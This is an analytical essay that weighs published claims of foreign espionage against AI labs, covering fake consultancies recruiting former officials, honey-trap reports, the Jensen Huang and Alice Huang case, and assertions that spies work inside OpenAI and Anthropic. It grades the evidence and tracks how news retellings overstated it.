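From December 2024 to March 2025, all four websites were on the same server as the site of Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese internet services company. The server belonged to the Chinese technology company Tencent, and FDD found only these five companies' sites on it. Many unrelated customers may share an ordinary commercial server, but a dedicated one usually has a single operator. Three of the four sites also shared a security certificate with Smiao's. An error message on Dustrategy's site exposed the name of a database table, "tp_smiao". (FDD dates that message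 to 19 March 2024, six days before its date for the registration of Dustrategy's domain, so one of the dates is probably wrong.)

This is strong evidence that one group built the four websites and that somebody at Smiao took part, but weaker evidence about who wanted them. Smiao's services included web development, so a customer could have ordered the sites. FDD concluded that the network was likely a Chinese intelligence operation because it resembled earlier ones, such as Yeo's, and because of the people it tried to hire. It is hard to explain as ordinary business why an invented company would advertise for laid-off officials and someone to document human rights abuses, but a private firm gathering information to sell could have placed the same advertisements.

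Reuters was more cautious, saying it could not determine whether the companies had links to the Chinese government, whether they had recruited any former federal workers or how Smiao was related to the other four. Its reporters' calls and emails went unanswered, and they found disconnected phone numbers and fake addresses, some of which led to empty fields. One RiverMerge advertisement had displayed more than 200 applications, but that doesn't establish that anyone was recruited.

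FDD's memo supports the words "AI researchers" with one specific piece of evidence, the case study on Dustrategy's website, from which FDD inferred that Dustrategy had probably wanted people with that experience. The case studies were no longer on the site by 18 March 2025. FDD doesn't quote an advertisement for an AI researcher or a message to one, and it doesn't identify anybody in AI who applied.

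A case study on a headhunter's website normally describes a past placement, so it is only indirect evidence of whom the firm hopes to hire next. Dustrategy also copied much of its site from Kforce, and FDD doesn't discuss whether the case studies were copied too. If they were, the one about an AI researcher may reflect Kforce's business rather than the network's interests. However, RiverMerge advertised for a geopolitical risk specialist, and Dustrategy had a case study about one. That match suggests that whoever wrote the case studies had the network's real interests in mind, which supports Lesser's view.

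Lesser had spoken of a broader network, so the evidence might lie outside these four firms. FDD found 19 related sites that claimed to be consultancies or headhunters, most of them near-copies of one another. Of the four main sites, three sought consultants in no particular field, and the fourth sought former government officials. FDD also says that Chinese intelligence has historically tried to recruit private-sector specialists in fields such as AI, but this is background, not a finding about this network. Lesser may have had evidence that FDD didn't publish. Based on the published evidence, the claim that the network targeted AI researchers would rate a 6 for credibility on the Admiralty scale, or a 3 if graded generously.

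FDD's later discoveries also point to officials and policy specialists as targets. Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025) describes a set of likely fraudulent sites, operating as far back as 2021, that FDD uncovered in September 2025. One had recently tried to recruit former federal workers and policy experts. The title of a July 2026 FDD brief, *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience*, describes much the same targets.

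Other outlets strengthened or changed the original claims. Cybersecurity Dive called the Smiao network "Chinese government-backed", dropping FDD's "likely". StratNews Global's *Research Reveals How Chinese Spy Network Targeting Fired US Officials* added to Lesser's remark the claim that Donald Trump and Elon Musk had fired the officials and AI researchers. Lesser had mentioned the mass layoffs only in connection with federal workers. The StratNews Global version implies that the network was pursuing dismissed government AI scientists, but neither Reuters nor FDD had given any evidence of this.

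### Company secrets and Silicon Valley engineers

American officials have warned since at least 2018 that fake recruiters seek company secrets as well as government ones. In August of that year, a senior counterintelligence official told Reuters that Chinese agencies were using false LinkedIn accounts to contact Americans with access to both, according to TheBlaze's *US intelligence official warns that Chinese government is running covert operation* (2018). Rodriguez (2018) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear how many LinkedIn members China had reached or how successful it had been.

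When the FBI seized the 13 websites, Dominique Evans, who heads its office in Norfolk, Virginia, said similarly that China pursues "U.S. innovation, research, and sensitive information" through deceptive techniques that include fake job postings. These could easily include what a lab knows. But Evans was describing China's methods in general, at the announcement of a case about security clearance holders, and she gave no example from a company. An earlier warning, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued in April 2025 and the FBI echoed, concerned current and former government employees, according to The Washington Times (2025).

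Claims that fake recruiters are contacting Silicon Valley engineers have no clear original source. The 2018 warning is early enough to be that source, but it refers to people with commercial secrets, not engineers in particular. Neither that warning nor Evans's remark includes an engineer's account, the name of a cover company or the text of a message. The security consultant James Mulvenon has described suspicious LinkedIn messages, but his account is one of the stories about seduction.

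LB.ua mentions a criminal case closer to Silicon Valley, in which American prosecutors have charged a Russian citizen with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and watching employees of a large defence technology company there. The charge is so far only an allegation. If it is true, a foreign state was interested in technology workers, but the charge is about watching employees rather than contacting them, and the company isn't described as an AI lab.

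Chinese embassies have rejected all of these claims. In March 2025 a spokesperson in Washington told Reuters that China was unaware of any of the companies in the Smiao network and respected data privacy and security. After the June 2026 seizures, the embassy called the alleged espionage threat "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", according to the Kyabram Free Press, an Australian newspaper. In November a spokesperson told CNN that China opposed the "so-called 'Chinese spy' narrative", according to Yeni Şafak's *Suspected Chinese operatives used fake firms to target US officials*.

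Of the three statements, only the March one addresses particular companies. The spokesperson may have believed it was accurate, since an intelligence service has no reason to tell an embassy press office the names of its cover companies. None of the statements explains who created the websites or paid for the reports.

### From officials to lab staff

The method would transfer easily to AI. Copying a website and generating a portrait takes little effort, and a recruiter who already has a false consultancy could change "geopolitical risk" to "AI policy" in an afternoon. An intelligence service that runs such firms and wants AI secrets would have good reason to try. Lab staff should therefore take the warnings about vague consulting work seriously, even though the published cases involve other professions.

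The payments might not work as well on frontier AI staff. A thousand dollars for a report is attractive to someone who has just lost a government job, and Lesser thinks the Smiao network was exploiting that. Engineers at leading labs are usually well paid, and some are waiting for valuable shares to vest, as Alfozan was. A recruiter might do better by offering them a senior job or money for a start-up, or by concentrating on contractors, who earn much less. An investigator who looked only for low-paid consulting contracts could miss these approaches.

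The known cases also reflect where people have looked. FDD found RiverMerge by searching LinkedIn for jobs in geopolitical risk. It found another network after Bill Hayton, a China specialist, asked publicly in June 2026 whether a firm approaching Western security analysts was a Chinese front. Bryant had former colleagues at the Pentagon who recognised the false think tank. Searches and contacts like these will mostly find recruiters who want policy specialists. AI engineers receive many genuine recruiting messages, so they may delete a false one without wondering who sent it.

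This only partly explains the lack of AI cases. Fake consultancies leave behind messages, contracts and payments, and CNN found a dozen people willing to talk about their dealings with such firms. If these firms were writing to lab staff in large numbers, some engineers would probably have come forward too. Their silence is a modest reason to doubt a mass campaign, but it doesn't rule out a few careful approaches to well-chosen people.

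## Reports of seduction and staged friendship

Instead of offering a job, a careful recruiter could approach an AI engineer as a friend or lover. Two newspaper reports made this idea widely known. In October 2025 The Times of London reported on "sex warfare" against American technology workers, but none of its best-known stories involves lab staff. A year later the Wall Street Journal described how OpenAI warns its staff about seduction, but its report covers training rather than incidents. A third claim, that a suspected Chinese spy targeted Jensen Huang while he ran the chip maker Nvidia, is much better supported, although most of the evidence is classified.

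### "Sex warfare" in The Times

The Times report was out by 23 October 2025, the date of a social media post about it in TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*. The newspaper had interviewed five American intelligence experts, according to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*. These are the main stories that the two outlets retell:

| Story | Who told it | Target | Link to a state |
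|---|---|---|---|
| Young Chinese women sent "very sophisticated" LinkedIn requests | James Mulvenon, about himself | A consultant | He inferred it from how alike and how polished the requests were |
| Two Chinese women tried to enter a conference in Virginia without showing invitations | Mulvenon | An event on the risks of Chinese investment, run by his firm | He inferred it from how much they knew about the event |
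| A Russian woman married an American and secretly gathered intelligence | An unnamed former intelligence officer | An aerospace engineer | Investigators reportedly found that she had attended a "soft power" school |
| Organisers of a Chinese start-up competition made a contestant wear a microphone | The contestant, an unnamed chief executive | A biotech company | He said government representatives sat at the back |
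| Klaus Pflugbeil tried to sell Tesla trade secrets to undercover agents | A court sentenced him to prison | A car maker's battery technology | None; he had used the secrets in his own business |

Only the first and third stories involve sex or romance. The last is the best documented, but it describes a commercial theft.

Mulvenon received the messages himself. He has studied espionage for three decades, so he may be better than most at recognising a false profile, and a foreign service might well take an interest in him. But he doesn't work at an AI company, and he is chief intelligence officer at Pamir Consulting, which sells risk assessments to American companies that invest in China. Fraudsters also use pictures of attractive women, and neither retelling mentions any sender asking him for anything.

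The story of the Russian wife is more serious because it includes a long relationship and an investigation. The former officer said that she had trained at a modelling academy, attended the "soft power" school, disappeared for a decade and come back as a cryptocurrency expert. That biography is odd, but it doesn't show who she worked for. The officer may have seen evidence that does, but he gave no name, date or court case. He now advises Silicon Valley founders on screening foreign investors. He also called marrying a target "so prevalent", but one marriage can't establish that.

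Outlets that repeated the claims made them sound more certain. TechSpot attributed them to "sources speaking with" The Times. Ynetnews opened by saying that an investigation "has revealed" that Chinese and Russian agencies are using women to spy on technology workers, although it relied on the same experts. It also worded Mulvenon's remarks differently, perhaps because someone translated them into Hebrew and back.

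Former CIA officers and other American officials later told NPR that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, routinely tries to recruit women and occasionally men for honey traps (*What's a Honey Trap?*, 2026). This makes the Times report more plausible but doesn't confirm any of its stories. The United States also used sexual entrapment against the Soviets, which complicates Mulvenon's remark that Americans don't do this kind of thing. Several former officials said that American services now prefer to appeal to ideology or offer money.

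NPR also warned that the tactic perpetuates racist and sexist stereotypes and casts suspicion on the vast majority of Chinese people, who have nothing to do with spying. The jokes about billionaires with Asian wives that followed the Times report are an example. The stereotype also makes the evidence less reliable, because someone who treats being young, attractive and Chinese as a sign of espionage will mistake many innocent messages for approaches.

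### What OpenAI teaches its staff

The Wall Street Journal published its report in mid-October 2026, just after the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden recorder. Its account of the training, which Mint republished, comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They described warnings about bribes, eavesdropping and seduction, as well as more mundane advice.

In the sessions, employees are told not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Honey traps come up in only some of the sessions, a detail that the German news agency dpa kept in its summary.

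In one story OpenAI tells in training, a foreign service tries to seduce an American diplomat in Russia. It sends a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he turns her away, it sends a redhead and then a young man. The people who described the training gave no name or date, and they took the lesson to be that the same thing could happen to OpenAI employees.

They did not say that it had happened. The article doesn't describe any lab employee reporting a bribe, a seduction or a false friendship. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that the company has a security team with experience in areas such as insider risk.

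A lab can start teaching this without having had an incident of its own. The US State Department gave its interns much the same warning, according to the head of a pro-democracy group, who describes his own briefing at age 21 in The Next Move's *How To Avoid Honeypots*. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The company has also hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Financial Times article. Such hires would probably bring government training habits with them, and perhaps the story about the diplomat.

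The scenarios could still be real events that a trainer disguised to protect an employee's privacy. The Journal's account neither suggests this nor rules it out.

Anthropic has been more definite about job applicants who use false identities. Before listing its shares in November 2026, it told investors, in a passage Constantin quotes, that "we have been" targeted by such applicants. A company selling shares has legal reasons to be careful when it says something has happened, but applying for a job under a false identity is not an approach to existing staff. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, but it presented this only as a possibility.

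### How a training scenario becomes an incident

The Journal's article opens by describing the meeting with the playground spy as though it had happened, and the first paragraph ends, "The stranger was a spy." The article doesn't identify this as "one of the scenarios" from OpenAI's training until the next paragraph. Anyone who read or copied only the first paragraph would believe that a spy had approached an OpenAI employee.

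NDTV avoided this mistake by introducing the playground story with "One scenario OpenAI reportedly shares", but it dropped other qualifications. The Journal attributed the threat to "outsiders, including competitors and state-sponsored actors". NDTV wrote that "foreign spies" could try to seduce employees, which left out competitors and the possibility that no state was involved. NDTV also changed the lesson of the diplomat story, that this could happen to employees, into a statement about spies: "they are relentless and they will keep trying."

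The word "could" disappeared from the main claim five weeks later. In November, the technology news site TechCrunch published an article about honey traps that summarized the Journal's report. In a Ukrainian version on the site Internetua, OpenAI has begun to warn employees about outsiders who are trying to get close to them to obtain company secrets. The Journal had described only warnings that outsiders could try this. The translator may have introduced the change, but a reader would think that OpenAI had noticed such people and was responding to them.

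| Version | What the reader learns about outsiders |
|---|---|
| Journal, opening paragraph | A spy befriended an employee |
| Journal, next paragraph | The opening was a training scenario |
| NDTV | Foreign spies could try to seduce staff |
| Internetua's version of TechCrunch | Outsiders are trying to get close to staff |

Another writer summarizing carelessly could then report that a spy had tried to befriend an OpenAI employee, and quote the Journal's opening paragraph word for word in support.

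### The claim about Jensen Huang

The claim that a Chinese spy targeted Jensen Huang, which spread widely in November 2026, can be traced to a report the New York Times published on 29 October. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quoted and linked to that report the same day. In *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, Swan, Haberman and colleagues wrote that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Surveillance of her revealed that the two had a close relationship. The reporters interviewed people briefed on the surveillance, who stayed anonymous because the intelligence was classified.

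A year earlier, a guest column in 世界日報, *エヌビディアCEO、中国のハニトラ疑惑が浮上！？* (2025, in Japanese), had suggested a possible honey trap involving Nvidia's CEO. The columnist had photographs of the CEO with the woman and press reports about Megaspeed, and he decided from her face that she was "clearly" Chinese. He was guessing, so the later report does not make his column good evidence.

The New York Times added detail over the next few weeks. *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, by Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, described a memo that circulated among senior officials in the spring. People briefed on the intelligence said that the Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang. The ministry wanted to learn about American AI chips and possibly to get Nvidia to push for selling its most advanced ones in China. On 22 November,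 *US tracked Alice Huang's links with China spy agency during Nvidia affair*, by Swan, Barnes and Haberman, reported that she had been in contact with a ministry officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. Megaspeed says she left her job there in August 2025, before that contact ended (The Straits Times, *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair*, 2026).

Part of this account has held up. Nvidia's spokesman first said that Jensen Huang's dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected" for a chief executive meeting a customer. Outlook India's *The Spy Game Behind The Nvidia Scandal* reports that on 8 November Huang told employees he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming the woman. Swan, Barnes and Haberman write that he acknowledged an affair only after the first report. He resigned on 12 November, after the newspaper had also reported an affair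 with a subordinate. The anonymous sources were therefore right about a relationship that Nvidia had described as ordinary business, which is some reason to believe them about the rest.

But officials who learned of an affair through surveillance could still be wrong about its purpose. NPR had not independently confirmed the reporting. Congress had received little of the intelligence, and the administration postponed a briefing meant to share more. Swan, Haberman and colleagues acknowledged in October that they didn't know what information Alice Huang had passed on or how valuable it was to China. None of these reports mentions a criminal charge against her, and she did not respond to the reporters' questions.

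It is also unclear whether the relationship or the recruitment came first. Infobae's *La mayor agencia de espionaje china reclutó a una mujer* (2026), a Spanish edition of the memo story, says the two were photographed together at a bar in Taipei in 2024. The reported contacts with the ministry began in spring 2025. Isaac Stone Fish, who runs a business intelligence firm focused on China, told NPR that the ministry could have approached her after it learned of the affair. That would still be an intelligence operation against Jensen Huang, but it would not have begun with a planned seduction. The dates are consistent with Stone Fish's theory but don't prove it, because spring 2025 may only be when American agencies first noticed the contacts.

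Desmond Shum, a Hong Kong businessman, doubts that she is a professional spy, because she posted pictures of country clubs and foreign trips on social media. That is reasonable evidence that she wasn't a trained officer, but weaker evidence that she wasn't an informant, since a businesswoman who reports to an officer has no need to hide her holidays. If she was one, she may not have had much choice. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency officer, pointed out that a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence collection.

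Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, took the other side. He argued that anyone who thinks the ministry wasn't at the centre of the operation must assume "that they are incompetent". This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. He also noted that the network's business matches the ministry's mission of defeating American export controls, but the minister announced that mission in April 2026, about a year after the reported contacts began.

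Trump said he didn't know that she was a spy, and that people say this about any beautiful woman from China. Such a prejudice exists, but he didn't address the reported contacts with an intelligence officer. Officials said that Trump regarded Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and that advisers had told him about the intelligence at least twice. China's embassy called the claims "groundless smears and slanders".

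On the Admiralty scale, the claim that American officials judged Alice Huang to be an asset could get a B2, since several people described the judgement and one newspaper has reported it in detail over several weeks. The claim that the ministry arranged the romance would get a 6 for credibility, because the intercepted messages aren't public and the officials quoted so far haven't explained how the relationship started.

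### Why such reports deserve attention

Intelligence services have long used honey traps. East Germany sent male officers to West Germany under false identities to form relationships with women in government offices, and some of the women passed on classified information. Intelligence professionals can fall for honey traps too. Katrina Leung, who was in business in Los Angeles, informed on China for the FBI for 18 years and earned $1.7 million from it. She had affairs with two FBI agents, and the bureau later concluded that she was also working for China.

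A person can disclose secrets to a romantic partner without anyone proving that a state planned the relationship. Rai reports in *From Nvidia to Micron* that Benjamin Bishop, an American defence contractor, met a 27-year-old Chinese woman at a military-related conference in Hawaii. He emailed her classified information about military planning, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department never established that she was an intelligence operative. If a lab employee did the same, a court might convict the employee without establishing whether a state was involved.

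Seduction may also be less common than its fame suggests. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman told NPR that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, now uses it less because digital methods work better. Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer who founded a software company, told TechCrunch that the attackers are usually not lovers and that friendship is the oldest deception. This fits Burkett's account of recruitment, in which an officer spends months being helpful and interested, an approach that is harder to notice than seduction by a stranger.

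People who do notice an approach have reasons to keep quiet. *How To Avoid Honeypots* is a first-person account by the head of the Renew Democracy Initiative, who met a young Ukrainian woman at a European conference in 2023. She asked where the group's chairman, the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, would be appearing. They met again at the Munich Security Conference, where she wanted him to get her into a dinner. He eventually called an acquaintance in federal law enforcement, "feeling pretty ridiculous", and began by apologising for wasting the man's time. He was single and had attended a briefing on this risk, whereas an engineer with a spouse and a job to lose would have more reason to say nothing.

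The authorities may keep quiet too. The US government did not warn Jensen Huang about what it had found, possibly because a warning could have alerted Alice Huang to the surveillance. An agency that had seen a lab employee in the same position might also stay silent. So the lack of public cases is weaker evidence here than it was for fake consultancies, which leave contracts and payments behind.

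### Contact, target, state and aim

None of the targets in The Times's stories was lab staff, and the evidence differs from story to story. Mulvenon certainly received messages from women on LinkedIn, but he inferred the Chinese connection, and nobody has reported what the women wanted. The former officer said that the Russian woman married the engineer and was after intelligence, but readers can't check the investigation he cited.

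The playground stranger and the diplomat's visitors in the Journal's account are characters in a training course. The Journal reports no claim that a seduction or false friendship actually took place. Its account is good evidence that OpenAI worries about such approaches, and the unnamed sources don't claim more than that.

The evidence in Jensen Huang's case is stronger on three of the questions. There was a relationship, and according to American intelligence, one of the two people in it was in touch with a Chinese intelligence officer. The reported aims included getting information about chips and influencing Nvidia's lobbying. But Huang ran a chip company, not a lab, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets had been compromised. If the intelligence is right, a Chinese service tried to use a personal relationship to reach one of the most important people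 in the AI industry. No public evidence shows that the same service has considered doing this to a lab researcher, though it would be surprising if it never had.

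## Claims that spies already work inside the labs

Several people have said that foreign spies already work at the labs, or that China has "penetrated" them. None has publicly identified a spy, and most infer this from how weak the labs' security seemed. They may still be right, because a company with thousands of employees can easily contain one spy even if almost everyone is honest. For the same reason, the claim is very weak evidence about any particular employee.

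| Speaker | Date | Claim | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Labs will leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months | Former OpenAI researcher |
| Edouard Harris | June 2024 | American AI work is "being stolen on a routine basis" | Co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI |
| Jeremie and Edouard Harris | April 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab | Gladstone AI |
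| Joshua Steinman | 2025 | OpenAI is "completely penetrated" | Former White House cyber official |
| Jacob Coxon | October 2026 | He is 90% sure that China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic | Former researcher at both |
| Randy Watt | October 2026 | One arrest means "half a dozen" more | Security consultant |

### What former researchers could see

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. The next month he told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both.

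Coxon didn't say he had seen a colleague asking odd questions or copying files, which a researcher in his position might notice. According to Infobae, he said that people at the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, although he considers the matter serious. Such talk is evidence of what his colleagues suspect, and their suspicions may come from the news. Coxon offered no evidence, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible.

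Triolo has a point, because the claim casts suspicion on Coxon's Chinese former colleagues but includes no facts that anyone could check. But Coxon was more careful than the headlines suggest. He named nobody, rejected stereotypes about Chinese staff and said he didn't want a "witch hunt". When Bet-David mentioned an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he didn't think the man was a spy. He also acknowledged that he was no expert on security procedures. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* leaves out these qualifications and calls his statement an "explosive revelation", although he had only said how confident he was that spies work at the labs.

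One of his supporting points, that the companies don't run background checks on employees, is doubtful. The Financial Times had reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google were screening staff and applicants more strictly. He may have meant that their checks fall far short of a government security clearance.

Aschenbrenner described conditions at the labs in more detail in *Lock down the labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published after OpenAI fired him. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with "basically no background-checking", that researchers talked about their work at parties, and that outsiders could look through office windows. He could have observed much of this himself, at least at OpenAI, but he did not say that he had met or detected a spy.

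He had also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed almost everyone who worked on Google's paper about its Gemini model and offered them senior jobs. If that's accurate, ByteDance was poaching staff under its own name.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the CCP within two years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The two years ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the labs and the intelligence services can say whether he was right. The progress of Chinese companies doesn't settle the question, because they do their own research and can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation that needs no help from anyone inside a lab. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*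 (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Chinese groups of distillation on a vast scale. Coxon himself attributes a significant part of China's progress to distillation.

Aschenbrenner also gave a reason to doubt the more extreme claims. He thought the CCP probably hadn't grasped the importance of AGI yet, and so wasn't trying as hard as it could to steal it.

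His dismissal gave him a grievance against OpenAI, and he denies its allegation that a document he shared contained sensitive information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. But he wrote his memo to the board before he was fired, so he didn't invent the concern afterwards.

### What insiders told Gladstone AI

Gladstone AI advises American federal agencies on AI. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, first investigated the labs in coordination with the State Department. When Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that theft was routine, the department replied that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously.

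The brothers then spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, lawyers and data centre builders. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, concluded that all the frontier labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Most of their sources are anonymous, and several were themselves guessing:

- A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence gave the assessment that the labs were almost certainly "severely penetrated". The report describes no incident behind it.
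- A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, talked about how compromised one lab "might be".
- A lab researcher repeated a running joke that the lab was China's leading one, because "probably" all its work was being spied on.
- A former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew that the CCP had probably penetrated it. He added that this was "just my guess".

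The insiders' accounts of security flaws are more credible. One former OpenAI researcher said he knew of a flaw that could give someone access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model, and of another that would have let any employee copy them out undetected. He said managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them. If he was right, a spy on the staff could have taken the weights, but that doesn't mean there was a spy. Harris and Harris argue that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too, which is plausible but still a guess.

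Two of the claims concern actual thefts. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and a former senior intelligence official said that China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it available to university students. Harris and Harris give no dates or details that would let a reader check either claim, so both get a 6 for credibility on the Admiralty scale. They also don't explain how the material got out. "Penetrated" could equally mean that a server was hacked or that an engineer was recruited, so the thefts, if they happened, may not have involved an insider.

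Harris and Harris say public cases have since justified the insiders' concerns. Their examples include the phishing campaign against OpenAI, which the company says it blocked, and the case of Linwei Ding, who they say "siphoned" Google's secrets to Chinese firms. Ding did steal the files, but the judge found no sign that he meant to give them to anyone in China's government. Neither case involved a lab employee working as an agent of a foreign intelligence service.

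Edouard Harris also told The Washington Times about a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The story is third-hand, since an insider had relayed the official's conversation with another employee. The brothers were right to object to the official's reasoning, because a thief has good reason to hide what he stole. But their own position is just as hard to test, since a lab with no signs of theft might be secure or might have been robbed by someone skilled enough to leave none.

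The brothers have contacts in the industry. Jeremie Harris told GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that conversations with friends at the labs, including OpenAI, had shaped their views. They say they were getting updates on secret training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. This is their best first-hand evidence, and it suggests that lab secrets were reaching outsiders through ordinary gossip. The brothers also have an interest in being believed, because they want a government-backed project to build superintelligence securely and repeatedly offer to brief officials in person.

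### Judgements from outside the labs

Steinman was a senior cyber official on the National Security Council during Donald Trump's first term, and later co-founded a company that sells industrial cybersecurity. He would have learned a lot in government about how China spies, but that term ended almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His remark about OpenAI was a bet, which shows his confidence but doesn't explain the reasons for it. The bet would also be hard to settle, because failing to find a spy would not prove him wrong.

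The Wall Street Journal article that quotes Watt, republished by Mint, doesn't mention any work his consultancy has done for a lab. His full remark was, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." That estimate depends on what share of offenders companies catch, and he gave no figure. It is also unclear whether he meant half a dozen spies. The "one guy" is Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations and isn't charged with working for a foreign state.

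Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is better placed to know than either of them, and his opinion deserves some weight, because he can presumably see his own company's security reports. In March 2025 he said that he assumed foreign intelligence services were interested in Anthropic and other labs, and that they had already had some success in obtaining sensitive information (Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*). But he was stating an assumption, not making a disclosure for the company. He described no case and was asking the government for help.

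In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called American labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" during an online argument with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). He also wrote that the labs were "fully penetrated", but called this "my own assumption". Aschenbrenner quoted the whole passage in his essay three months later. In August 2025 War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) used the Swiss cheese phrase just before citing Gladstone's report. A reader who sees the phrase in all three places could easily think that several investigators had found the same thing.

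Lohn (2026) made a more modest claim in testimony published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describing AI developers as "relative upstarts who have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage campaigns". The former researchers' accounts support this description, but the companies' inexperience does not establish that anyone has exploited it.

### The chance of at least one spy

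Coxon's 90% sounds like an alarming claim about the people who work at labs, but it requires very few of them to be spies. Suppose a lab has n employees, and each has the same small probability p of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance that one employee is honest is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one spy is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5,000 employees, this reaches 90% when p is only about 0.046%, or one in roughly 2,200. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. For a company of that size, the results are:

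| Chance that a given employee is a spy | Expected number of spies among 5,300 staff | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.1 | 65% |
| 1 in 2,300 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% |

Someone who is 90% sure that Anthropic has a spy can therefore believe that it has two or three, and that more than 99.9% of its staff are innocent. Coxon was talking about both Anthropic and OpenAI. If he meant that he was 90% sure that both had spies, and OpenAI were the same size, the share of spies would rise to about one employee in 1,800, and more than 99.9% of staff would still be innocent.

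The plausibility of the claim depends heavily on the size of the company. If one person in 2,300 is a spy, a lab with 500 employees has only about a 20% chance of having at least one. Labs have hired thousands of people in a few years, so the claim would have become more plausible even if spies had become no more common among new hires.

Real employees aren't all equally likely to be spies, and their chances aren't independent. A researcher is a more attractive recruit than a receptionist, but this makes little difference to the result as long as nobody's individual chance is large. The lack of independence matters more. If a service that gets one person into a lab tends to get in several, the spies will be concentrated in fewer companies, and any given lab is less likely to have one than the table suggests.

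The formula shows how little someone has to assume to reach 90%, but not whether p is one in 2,000 or one in 2 million, and nobody in this debate has offered a way to measure p. The formula also doesn't show how often approaches occur. A spy might have been working for a state before joining the lab, or might have volunteered, and most approaches may fail, so two spies could result from no approaches, two or hundreds.

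### What people use the claims to argue for

People who agree that China has penetrated the labs draw different conclusions. Coxon thinks it weakens the case for racing, because China can steal any advance and catch up. He would rather slow American development, which he believes would also slow China, and reach an international agreement on how much to spend on safety research.

Aschenbrenner had the same fear and wanted to protect the American lead. He called for security clearances, constant monitoring of researchers and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", with the government's help. Harris and Harris wanted thorough checks on researchers' families and travel, and suggested that staff might have to hand over their personal phones for review. Amodei wanted the labs to work more closely with intelligence agencies. Andreessen concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately.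 Security companies can use the same claims to sell their services.

The claims may still be true, but their popularity is poor evidence for them, because a claim that is hard to test and useful to so many people will circulate whether or not it is true.

Better vetting would be useful even if the claims are false, because a lab with no spies could still hire one. But it would be hard to do well. At a company with 5,300 staff and two spies, a check that caught every spy and wrongly flagged only one honest employee in 20 would flag about 265 innocent people along with the two spies. A lab could reasonably use that result to decide whom to look at more closely, but not whom to dismiss.

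### Barring foreign employees

The Information, as cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, reported that Trump administration officials considered going well beyond vetting by barring foreign employees of American labs from using frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported that several administration officials see Chinese nationals working at AI companies as a national security vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

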